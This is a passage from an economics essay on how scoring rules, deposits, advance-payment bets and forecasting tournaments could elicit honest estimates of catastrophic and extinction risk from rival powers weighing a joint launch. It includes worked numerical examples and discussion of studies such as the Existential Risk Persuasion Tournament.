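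The logarithmic rule does better because its penalties depend on the ratio between the probability a power reports and the one it believes. Under the quadratic rule, a shift of three percentage points costs the same near zero as it does near 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, if A reports 1% when it believes 4%, it loses 1.39k more than if it had been honest if the catastrophe happens (1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4), and gains only 0.03k if it doesn't. But an honest power would also face a heavy penalty if the catastrophe happened. A would owe $25tn after honestly reporting 4%, and a power that had honestly reported 0.1% would owe $53tn.

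The logarithmic rule is also weaker against exaggeration than against understatement. Suppose A, B and C believe the risk is 2%, 4% and 6%, so C can save $120bn by reporting 9%. The quadratic rule would need a scale of $133tn to deter C, less than it needed to deter A from understating the risk. The logarithmic rule would need $19tn, more than twice what it needed for A, because the ratio between 6% and 9% is much smaller than the ratio between 4% and 1%.

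Peer prediction looks cheaper in the worked case, where a prior of 30% required a scale of only $1.9tn, although an honest A could still lose up to $1.1tn if another power's study happened to contradict its own. The required scale rises to about $420tn at a prior of 1%, which is closer to the risks these powers are discussing.

The scale partly overstates what a rule needs. The payer can add any sum that depends only on whether the catastrophe happens, such as a refund of most of the $205tn, without changing A's incentives. A simple bet shows the limit to this approach. Suppose A may report less than 1% only if it agrees to receive $67bn after a safe launch and pay $6.6tn after a catastrophe. If A believes the risk is 1%, it expects to break even, and if it believes the risk is 4%, it expects to lose $200bn. No proper rule can deter A from reporting 1% when it believes 4% with a smaller difference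 between what it would owe after a catastrophe under the two reports. To keep A willing to report 1% when it believes 1%, the rule must pay more for the low report after a safe launch, and this reward offsets part of the penalty for lying.

### Charging for interests that the payer only partly knows

Supporters of payment reply that nobody has to outbid A, because a $1bn score is enough under the compensation rule. This reply depends on how precisely the payer knows the gain she deducts.

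Boutilier considers a decision maker who knows only upper and lower limits, at most δ apart, on what each decision is worth to the expert. Suppose she knows that a launch is worth between $175bn and $225bn to A and that stopping is worth between −$25bn and +$25bn, so that δ is $50bn. If she deducts $175bn for a launch and $25bn for stopping, but the true values are $225bn and −$25bn, A still gains $100bn by getting the project approved. This is the worst case, in which the remaining gain is 2δ. She can halve this maximum by estimating every value at the same point in its range, such as the midpoint.

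Under the quadratic rule, a lie of size d costs kd², so A may misreport by as much as

d = √(2δ/k).

With k at $1bn and δ at $50bn, the formula gives 1,000 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. To keep A's report within one percentage point of its belief, the payer needs a scale of $1,000tn, or $500tn if she uses midpoints. Without the deduction she would need $2,000tn, so deducting the gain reduces the scale by only half, or three-quarters with midpoints. The logarithmic rule would need about $90tn for beliefs near 4%, or $45tn with midpoints. If the payer could afford a quadratic scale of only $10tn, she would have to know A's $200bn interest to within $500m, or 0.25%.

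Boutilier also suggests that the bounds may be less discouraging than they look, because misreporting does harm only if it changes the decision, and it is most tempting near the threshold, where the payer loses little by choosing wrongly. Suppose the group is indifferent at a 5% risk, and a catastrophe would leave it $10tn worse off than a safe launch. Each percentage point of risk is then worth $100bn. If A misreports by one point, the mean moves by a third of a point, and the group loses at most $33bn.

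This helps less as the possible catastrophe gets worse. If the catastrophe would cost the group $1,000tn, the same misreport could cost $3.3tn. To cut that loss to $33bn, the payer would have to keep A's misreport to a hundredth of a percentage point. A's cost of lying is proportional to the square of the lie's size, so the payer would have to multiply the scale of the payments by 10,000.

The other reason is that the rule needs to penalize lies steeply only around the threshold. A rule with all its steepness at a single point works like the bet described above. It could hold A's lie to one percentage point with a penalty of about $10tn, or $5tn with midpoints, instead of the quadratic rule's $1,000tn scale. But when the powers average their reports, A has no fixed threshold. To get approval, A has to report less than 1% if B and C report 6% and 8%, but any report below 5% is enough if they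 report 4% and 6%. The payer would have to make the rule steep over this whole range, which raises the cost again.

A also has reason to mislead the payer about its interests. If A persuades her that a launch worth $200bn to it is worth only $120bn, she deducts $120bn and A keeps the other $80bn, so it again gains by understating the risk. Under the version of the rule that satisfies strong participation, the payer pays A its supposed gain whenever the project stops. A then does better to claim a gain of $300bn, because it would receive that amount if the project stops but would really gain only $200bn from a launch. This gives it a reason to exaggerate the risk.

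Boutilier suggests that a payer might infer limits on an expert's interests from observed behavior. For example, if A has spent $40bn developing the project, it presumably values a launch at $40bn or more. But the payer can infer little from this about the upper limit, and a government that knew how the payer would interpret its budget could move some of the spending elsewhere.

### Collecting from a power that can refuse

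Under strong participation, the payer would owe A $200bn whenever the project stopped. B and C together gain less than that from stopping it, and the three powers have no richer principal above them to make up the difference.

Nobody can make A pay after a launch either, so the powers would have to collect a deposit in advance. If every penalty comes out of the deposit, its size limits how large a gain from lying any proper rule can outweigh. For low risks, the limit is about 1% of the deposit for each percentage point by which A misstates the risk. With a $1tn deposit, the powers could deter a three-point lie only if A gained less than about $30bn from it.

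Under the compensation rule, a deposit of $300bn might be enough. The first $200bn would cover the charge for a launch. The remaining $100bn could deter a lie of one point if errors in estimating A's interests left A with a temptation of no more than $1bn. A deposit of less than $200bn would not stop A from launching alone and abandoning the money.

B and C could not hold the deposit, because they would gain by declaring that A had forfeited it. Whoever held it would have to resist pressure from all three powers, possibly for decades, while waiting to see whether the project caused harm.

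Payments therefore seem usable when a power's stake, or the part of it that the payer can't measure, is at most a few billion dollars and the power will deposit tens or hundreds of times as much. A small contained trial might meet these conditions. A project worth $200bn to one power would meet them only if its rivals could measure that stake almost exactly. The best evidence that payments can work for stakes this large would be a case in which a government left a comparable deposit beyond its own control and accepted losing it after an unwelcome decision.

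### Whether people are honest when honesty pays

All these calculations assume that a power wants the highest average payment, but people who dislike risk may accept a lower average for a more certain payment. The quadratic rule pays a report of 50% the same amount whatever happens, so cautious people move their reports towards 50%. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, calculate that someone with a plausible degree of risk aversion who believes 30% would do best to report 34%. A government facing a possible charge of $205tn would also have good reason to be cautious.

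Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no schedule of fixed payments can guarantee that people report honest probabilities if their attitudes to risk are unknown. The payer observes only the outcome, while a person's report depends on both their belief and their attitude to risk.

Paying a forecaster in chances of winning a fixed prize keeps a dislike of risk from changing the forecaster's best report. Miller and colleagues proposed this for peer prediction, and Schlag and van der Weele trace the idea to Cedric Smith in 1961. The payer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins if the squared error of the forecast is below it.

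In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) tested this method on 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. The students knew how many balls of each color were in an urn and reported the probability of drawing a particular color. After ten practice rounds, each student played one round for lottery chances and one for money under the quadratic rule. The average squared distance from the true probability, in percentage points, was 106 with lottery chances and 170 with money. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. More risk-averse students moved their reports further towards 50% when playing for money, but not when playing for lottery chances.

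Harrison and colleagues got a similar result when people had to judge the odds for themselves. They briefly showed 138 participants a spinning cage of red and white balls and asked how many of the 100 balls were red. Those playing for a chance at $50 were off by 12.8 balls on average, compared with 15.2 for those paid in money. Hossain and Okui note that an earlier experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found that lottery payments performed worse than money. But Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, in *Replication*, found that Hossain and Okui's results held when different people used each rule.

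Lottery payments would not make it cheaper to deter A from misreporting. Reporting just under 1% instead of 4% lowers A's chance of winning by only 0.09 percentage points, so the prize would have to be worth $222tn. Hossain and Okui also warn that their rule fails if the forecaster has a personal stake in the event. They cite Karni and Safra's proof that no scoring rule can elicit the probability in that case unless the payer fully knows the forecaster's utility function.

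Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that lottery payments can also distort the reports of people with no stake. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had selected a red urn, then asked them to report that probability, so an honest answer only required repeating the number. The prize was $8, and the researchers told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. Some students also saw how each report would affect their chance of winning under either outcome, and some of those students had a calculator that combined the two chances into one.

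| What the students saw | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No exact chances | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Exact chances | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Half the students who were not shown their exact chances of winning told the truth in all ten rounds, compared with only 15% of those who saw them but had no calculator. In another group, which learned the chances gradually from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When asked to choose between pairs of lotteries, without any mention of beliefs, most people still did not choose the pair that gave them the best chance of winning.

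Among students who saw the exact chances but had no calculator, most false reports lay between the true probability and 50%. They seem to have been hedging. Someone who knows the chance of red is 80% but reports 70% lowers their overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, and raises their chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%.

The trade looks even better to a power that is nearly certain a launch would be safe. A power that believed the risk was 1% but reported 11% would raise its chance of winning after a catastrophe from 2% to 21%, and lower its chance after a safe launch by only about one point. If all three powers overstated the risk like this, their mean report would be well above 5%, and they would stop a project that none of them considered dangerous.

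Later work supports parts of this finding. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which suggests that incentive-compatible methods do not always produce better data than asking people without paying for accuracy. None of this contradicts Hossain and Okui, because they compared two forms of payment, while Danz and colleagues kept the same form and varied how much people knew about it.

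The simplest response is to promise people that honest reports will earn them the most, without showing the exact formula. Only one of the 60 students in the group that wasn't told the exact chances asked for the details. Governments would all ask for the details and would not sign an agreement without them. They could also hire analysts to do the arithmetic, which might reduce mistakes. Among the students with a calculator, those who did better on a short reasoning test made fewer false reports.

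None of these students gained anything from the decision their reports might lead to, so the experiments do not test the compensation rule. Researchers could test it by adding a private bonus to Danz and colleagues' design. For example, they could tell participants that the risk is 14% and pay the bonus for any report below 5%. With an $8 quadratic score, a lie of nine points costs 6.5 cents on average, so a 10-cent bonus should tempt a participant who cares only about money. Deducting the bonus should make an honest report pay the most again, and researchers could then vary how precisely they knew the bonus before setting the deduction. If participants lied less than the bounds allow, perhaps because they disliked lying, smaller payments might be enough. If many still lied after an exact deduction, knowing a power's interests precisely would not be enough to get an honest estimate.

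## Scoring estimates of events that no one would survive

The simplest bet that would deter A from understating the risk pays A $67bn after a safe launch and charges A $6.6tn after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will collect the $6.6tn, and the bet becomes a $67bn reward for reporting a low risk. Every score that depends on the outcome has this weakness.

### What a score rewards when only survivors collect

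Suppose the payer can settle a score only if the world survives. A power that believes the risk is p and reports r then expects

(1 − p) · S(r, no catastrophe),

where S(r, no catastrophe) is the payment for that report after a safe outcome. Under the quadratic rule this payment is k(1 − r²), which is highest when r is zero. A power that believes the risk is 4% and one that believes it is 40% both do best to report zero. With k at $1bn, A now earns about $1.5m on average by lowering its report from 4% to 0.9%. Under a score that always paid out, the same lie would cost it $961,000.

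Changing the payment formula wouldn't help. The power's belief, p, affects its expected payment only through the factor 1 − p, which scales the payment for every report equally, so the same report pays best whatever the power believes.

Deposits don't help either, although they stop powers from refusing to pay. A power that has deposited $300bn would lose it in an extinction whatever it had reported, because nobody would survive to return the money or spend it.

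Reputation has a similar gap. States that expect to deal with one another again may tell the truth now so that others will believe them later. A 4% chance that there will be no later round weakens this motive only slightly. The greater difficulty is that the event that would expose the lie would also kill everyone who might hold it against the liar. Suppose the powers approve ten projects in turn, each with a 4% risk, and A reports 0% every time. The world has a 66% chance of surviving all ten, and if it does, A's forecasts will have scored better than those of a power that honestly said 4%. A's reputation would suffer only if a defector, an intercepted memo or some other source revealed its real estimates. If A expects the project to end the rivalry in its favor, it expects no later round in which its reputation would matter, even if everyone lives.

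### When money is worth less after the event

Extinction is the extreme case of *state-dependent utility*, in which money is worth more or less to someone depending on which event occurs. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband has a paralyzing nerve disease and might recover within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered. Suppose she would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she puts his chance of recovery at 90%. If money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, the same choice means that she puts it at 82%. The observer cannot tell from her bets which estimate is right.

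The quadratic rule fails in the same way, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Let w be the value of a dollar after a catastrophe, compared with a dollar otherwise. The best report r then satisfies

r/(1 − r) = w · p/(1 − p).

The table applies this to the three powers, assuming they care only about the score and have no stake in the decision.

| Value of a dollar after a catastrophe | A (believes 4%) | B (believes 6%) | C (believes 8%) | Mean report |
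|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 7.7% | 11.3% | 14.8% | 11.3% |
| $1 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 cents | 3.2% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 cents | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a catastrophe took away a fifth of money's value, the mean would fall below the 5% limit and the project would go ahead, although no power had any interest in launching it. Reports can also be too high, since a damaged country that survives may need money more than before. The payer can't correct the reports without knowing w. A report of 4% could come from a power that believes 4% and values money equally with or without a catastrophe, or from one that believes 29% and would have little use for money after a catastrophe.

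Leonard Savage, whose theory of probability rests on choices between bets, admitted to Robert Aumann that this problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas).

Paying in lottery tickets corrects for dislike of risk but not for a stake in the event beyond the payment, and every power has such a stake in a planetary catastrophe. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane and Winkler (1988) compared lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. They found that a lottery elicits the true probability from an expert who has no other stake in the event, and that scoring rules and promissory notes come close if the payments are small. But when the expert has another stake and doesn't value every extra dollar equally, all three can elicit a false probability.

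Some theorists have tried to measure how much money is worth in each event. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed in 1990 to let people compare prizes they would receive in different events. Tsakas objects that such methods depend on hypothetical choices and are cumbersome. Edi Karni showed in 1999 that a payer can approach the true belief by making the payments larger and larger, but the payments would be extreme, and payments of any size would be worthless in an event that no one survives.

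Hanson took another approach in *Eliciting Objective Probabilities via Lottery Insurance Games* (2003), eliciting the probability that someone with a known common prior would hold after seeing a participant's evidence, rather than the participant's own belief. That probability is enough for a payer who wants to know what evidence a power has seen. The participants play an insurance game before any evidence arrives. If they reach an equilibrium, they will afterwards value lottery tickets equally whichever event occurs, so a proper scoring rule paid in tickets works again. This could suit a committee at the start of a research program, but the three powers' scientists already have their evidence. Insurance also can't make a ticket valuable to someone who won't be alive to use it.

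Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something else, a *proxy* that is connected with the event but that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife says that if he recovers, there is an 80% chance that he got the drug, and if he doesn't, a 40% chance. Only one belief about his recovery fits these answers, because

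0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

She must therefore put her husband's chance of recovery in the trial at 25%. The same figures imply a 10% chance if he gets the placebo, the same chance she would have given him without a trial. A payer can score both of her answers because, once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which treatment he had.

With extinction, the payer can score only the answer that applies if people survive. In theory, the payer can still learn A's belief about the risk if the powers toss a coin to decide whether to launch and a catastrophe can happen only after a launch. Before the toss, A forecasts whether there will be a launch, and the payer settles that forecast if the world survives. Since A's answer matters only in worlds that survive, A does best to give the chance of a launch in those worlds, which is (1 − p)/(2 − p). If A believes the risk is 4%,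 it should answer 48.98% instead of 50%, and the payer can work back to the 4%. But the powers would have to let a coin decide whether to risk extinction, and A would lose only about $58,000 by pretending to believe the risk is 1% if k were $1bn.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

A more practical fix is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports a second bet on the same terms, in which he paid Greg Colburn $250 for a promise of $500. The pessimist has extra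 money to spend in the meantime, and Caplan gets his money back with a profit if he is right.

The terms of such a bet depend on interest as well as on belief. If a pessimist receives an amount L now and expects to face repayment in T years with probability 1 − p, the fair repayment is

L(1 + i)ᵀ/(1 − p),

where i is the interest rate, after inflation, at which the pessimist could otherwise borrow. Over ten years, someone who sees no risk should agree to repay $122 for every $100 if the rate is 2%, and $134 if it is 3%. Someone who can borrow at 2% but sees a 9% chance of doom should also agree to $134. One percentage point of annual interest therefore shifts the terms about as much as a 10% chance of doom. The difference between A's 4% and C's 8% is worth only about 0.4 of a point.

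Caplan's terms amount to a thirteen-year loan to Yudkowsky at 5.5% a year. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2%, the bet was good for him only if he put the chance of doom above 35%. If he could only have borrowed at 6%, the bet was good for him whatever he believed. We can therefore infer little about his estimate from his acceptance unless we also know his finances.

Market interest rates also reflect a mix of these motives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI to transform the economy, whether they think it will kill them or make them rich, since either gives them less reason to save. In one standard model, a rise in annual growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. If a power demanded steep terms for an advance payment, its rivals couldn't tell whether it feared a catastrophe or expected a boom.

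Advance payment works with any proper scoring rule, as well as with a simple bet. The payer gives the power at once what it would have received after a catastrophe. If the world survives, she pays the rest of what the rule awards for survival. Under the quadratic rule, with k at $1bn, a power that reports 4% gets $78m now and another $920m later. Its average payment is the same as under the ordinary rule, so it still does best by reporting honestly. As long as it reports a risk below 50%, it never has to repay anything, so the payer does not have to collect money from a government.

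The wrong interest rate can also ruin this scheme. The payer has to add interest to the later payment to make up for the delay. Suppose the delay is ten years and her rate is one percentage point a year lower than the rate at which A values the money. A then cares more about the advance, which is larger for higher reports, so if it believes the probability is 4%, it does best to report 13%. If her rate is one point too high, A does best to report zero. Selling claims on a safe launch has the same weakness, since the buyer pays about 95 cents now for a dollar later.

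A shorter delay almost eliminates the error. If a catastrophe would follow within a month of launch or not at all, misjudging the annual rate by one point would move A's report only from 4% to 4.1%. But if the catastrophe happens, A benefits only from the part of the advance it has already spent. Advance payment therefore works best when the wait is long enough for A to spend the money but short enough that interest hardly matters, perhaps a year or two.

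### A tournament on human extinction

Reciprocal scoring avoids the problem of collection because it needs no outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and specialists in particular threats forecast short-run and long-run dangers to humanity, explained their reasoning, and spent four months trying to persuade one another. The organizers paid for persuasive arguments as well as forecasts.

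In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind and give its results for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

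The experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters' median, and the experts' upper quartile was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideally rational in weighing faint evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They support this explanation with the finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a follow-up study in which the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview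 that go well beyond AI.

The most worried participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, which counts directly against using reciprocal scoring here. People who misjudge a panel in the direction of their own opinion will report a number close to that opinion and expect to be paid for it. The differences in payment were also unlikely to influence anyone's report. If the payment falls with the square of the distance from the panel's median and has a scale of $1,000, a forecaster who reports 0.38% when the median is 3% loses 69 cents.

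For rival powers, the choice of panel would matter more than the scoring. A would ask for superforecasters and C for AI experts, and neither would have to lie to get the estimate it wanted. The tournament also weakens Harsanyi's argument that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. Its participants had no armies and little to gain, but after sharing their best arguments for four months they disagreed about as much as before. If A says 0.4% and C says 3% after exchanging all their evidence, their rivals would be wrong to infer that one of them is hiding something.

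### Forecasting something that people will live to see

A payer can also score forecasts of earlier events that are relevant to the catastrophe. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it would not. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, which require the growth to exceed the previous peak so that a recovery from a slump doesn't count.

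At these stakes, the fast-growth side needs a 20% chance of such growth to break even. But this bet, too, will be settled only if people survive. Someone who believes that explosive growth has a 20% chance, and that in half of those cases AI would kill everyone before anybody paid, should expect the fast-growth side to win only 11% of the bets that people live to settle, and so should refuse to back it. Bets on an event that seems harmless can therefore understate a danger that tends to accompany the event.

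Even perfect forecasts of an earlier event don't show how likely that event is to lead to catastrophe. Suppose A and C agree that a new organism has a 50% chance of spreading beyond its target region within two years, and that it is harmless if it doesn't. A thinks a wider spread would bring an 8% risk of catastrophe, and C thinks 16%. They will earn the same score for forecasting the spread, but A's overall estimate of the risk is 4% and C's is 8%. A could also forecast the spread honestly, to protect its score, and lie about what would follow.

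The tournament suggests this difficulty is real, because the people most worried about AI did not make especially extreme short-run forecasts. Scoring those forecasts would therefore show little about whether their long-run worries were justified.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasting milestones to forecasting extinction, because milestones are not unique and are less rare, and skill at predicting some of them is evidence of skill at predicting others. They warn that the way milestones are defined can make such forecasts meaningless. More than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined intelligence by scores on graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. For the rival powers, a good milestone would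 be a physical measurement from a contained trial, fixed in advance and hard to reinterpret.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would apply even if every forecaster were honest. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability estimate must be able to justify the estimate to those who doubt it. They see three ways to do so. An insurer can point to the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to show how likely it is. Astronomers can combine a physical model with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a large one occurs, but nobody has such a model of how future technology will develop and be controlled. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which they describe as a guess. They read the tournament participants' written explanations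 and found the same speculation that anyone might offer.

This objection is stronger for some projects than for others. Volcanoes have put sulphate into the upper atmosphere many times, so the powers could justify at least part of an estimate for that method of cooling the planet. They would have much less evidence for a self-spreading genetic change, and least of all for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

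Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't justify trusting their judgment about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

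Those figures overstate the difficulty, because most of the forecasts are of ordinary events on which the two forecasters don't differ, and luck on those events hides the difference between them. That luck cancels if both forecast the same events. If those events also all have a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions are enough under either rule. Forecasting that many rare events would be laborious but possible, and it could expose a habit of overstating small risks. It still would not show that someone good at forecasting dam failures and bank runs is good at forecasting extinction, so the lack of comparable events seems the stronger part of the objection.

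They also suspect that published estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. Now that the tournament's medians are public, anyone whose payment depends on matching other forecasters can start from them. And because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for a mistaken report of zero, a forecaster who is unsure between several numbers has a reason to pick a high one. That last argument doesn't hold for extinction, because nobody would survive to impose the penalty, so a forecaster who cared only about a score would report zero.

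Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They add that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

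This reply matters more for a joint launch than for general policy, because the powers must act on some view of the risk. If they launch, they are treating the risk as low enough, even if no one has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. When one power can impose a project on the whole planet, B and C could use the same principle to place the burden on A. A would then have to justify a *low* estimate to people with reasonable doubts, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards it could rarely do so for an unprecedented technology.

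They claim only that these probabilities lack support, and that this could in theory change. They don't claim that probabilities of unique events are meaningless. Giving the evidence along with an estimate would meet part of their objection.

### Whether a shared catastrophe makes rivals honest

Scoring would matter less if extinction gave every power the same interest. A power that would die with the rest already has as strong a reason to take the risk seriously as any payment could give it, and it might want the others to know the truth.

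In the main example, B opposes the project. Suppose instead that A would gain $200bn from a safe launch and B would gain $50bn, and that both would lose the same amount in a catastrophe. A power that gains G from success and loses L from catastrophe should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to G/(G + L).

| Each power's loss from a catastrophe | Highest risk A accepts | Highest risk B accepts | Gap | Ratio |
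|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn | 16.7% | 4.8% | 11.9 points | 3.5 |
| $100,000bn | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.15 points | 4.0 |

As the loss grows, the gap between the two limits almost disappears. If A believed the risk was 4% and stood to lose $100,000bn, a launch would cost it $3.8tn on average, and it would want to stop the project as much as anyone. With the smaller loss, the same belief would make a launch worth $152bn to A. The argument works well for risks of a few percent, where a large enough catastrophe removes A's reason to lie.

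It works less well when the risk is small. Suppose both powers believe the risk is 0.1% and a catastrophe would cost each of them $100,000bn. On average, A would gain $100bn from a launch and B would lose $50bn, so A has as much reason as ever to understate the risk. At this level, the ratio between the limits is what matters, and it stays near four to one however large the loss becomes.

Honest estimates differ by more than that. In the tournament, the two medians differed by a factor of eight, and the more distant quartiles by a factor of at least a hundred. Even if A and B had identical interests and would both accept a risk of up to 0.2%, a power that honestly put the risk at 0.02% would launch, while one that put it at 2% would try to prevent the launch. Such powers could pool their estimates without fear of deception, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but they would still need to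 decide whose judgment to give more weight.

The argument also assumes that a power which holds back avoids the catastrophe. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that C will launch if A doesn't, at the same risk and with no benefit to A. Holding back then removes only a tenth of the danger. For a loss of $100,000bn, the highest risk that A should accept rises from 0.2% to 2%.
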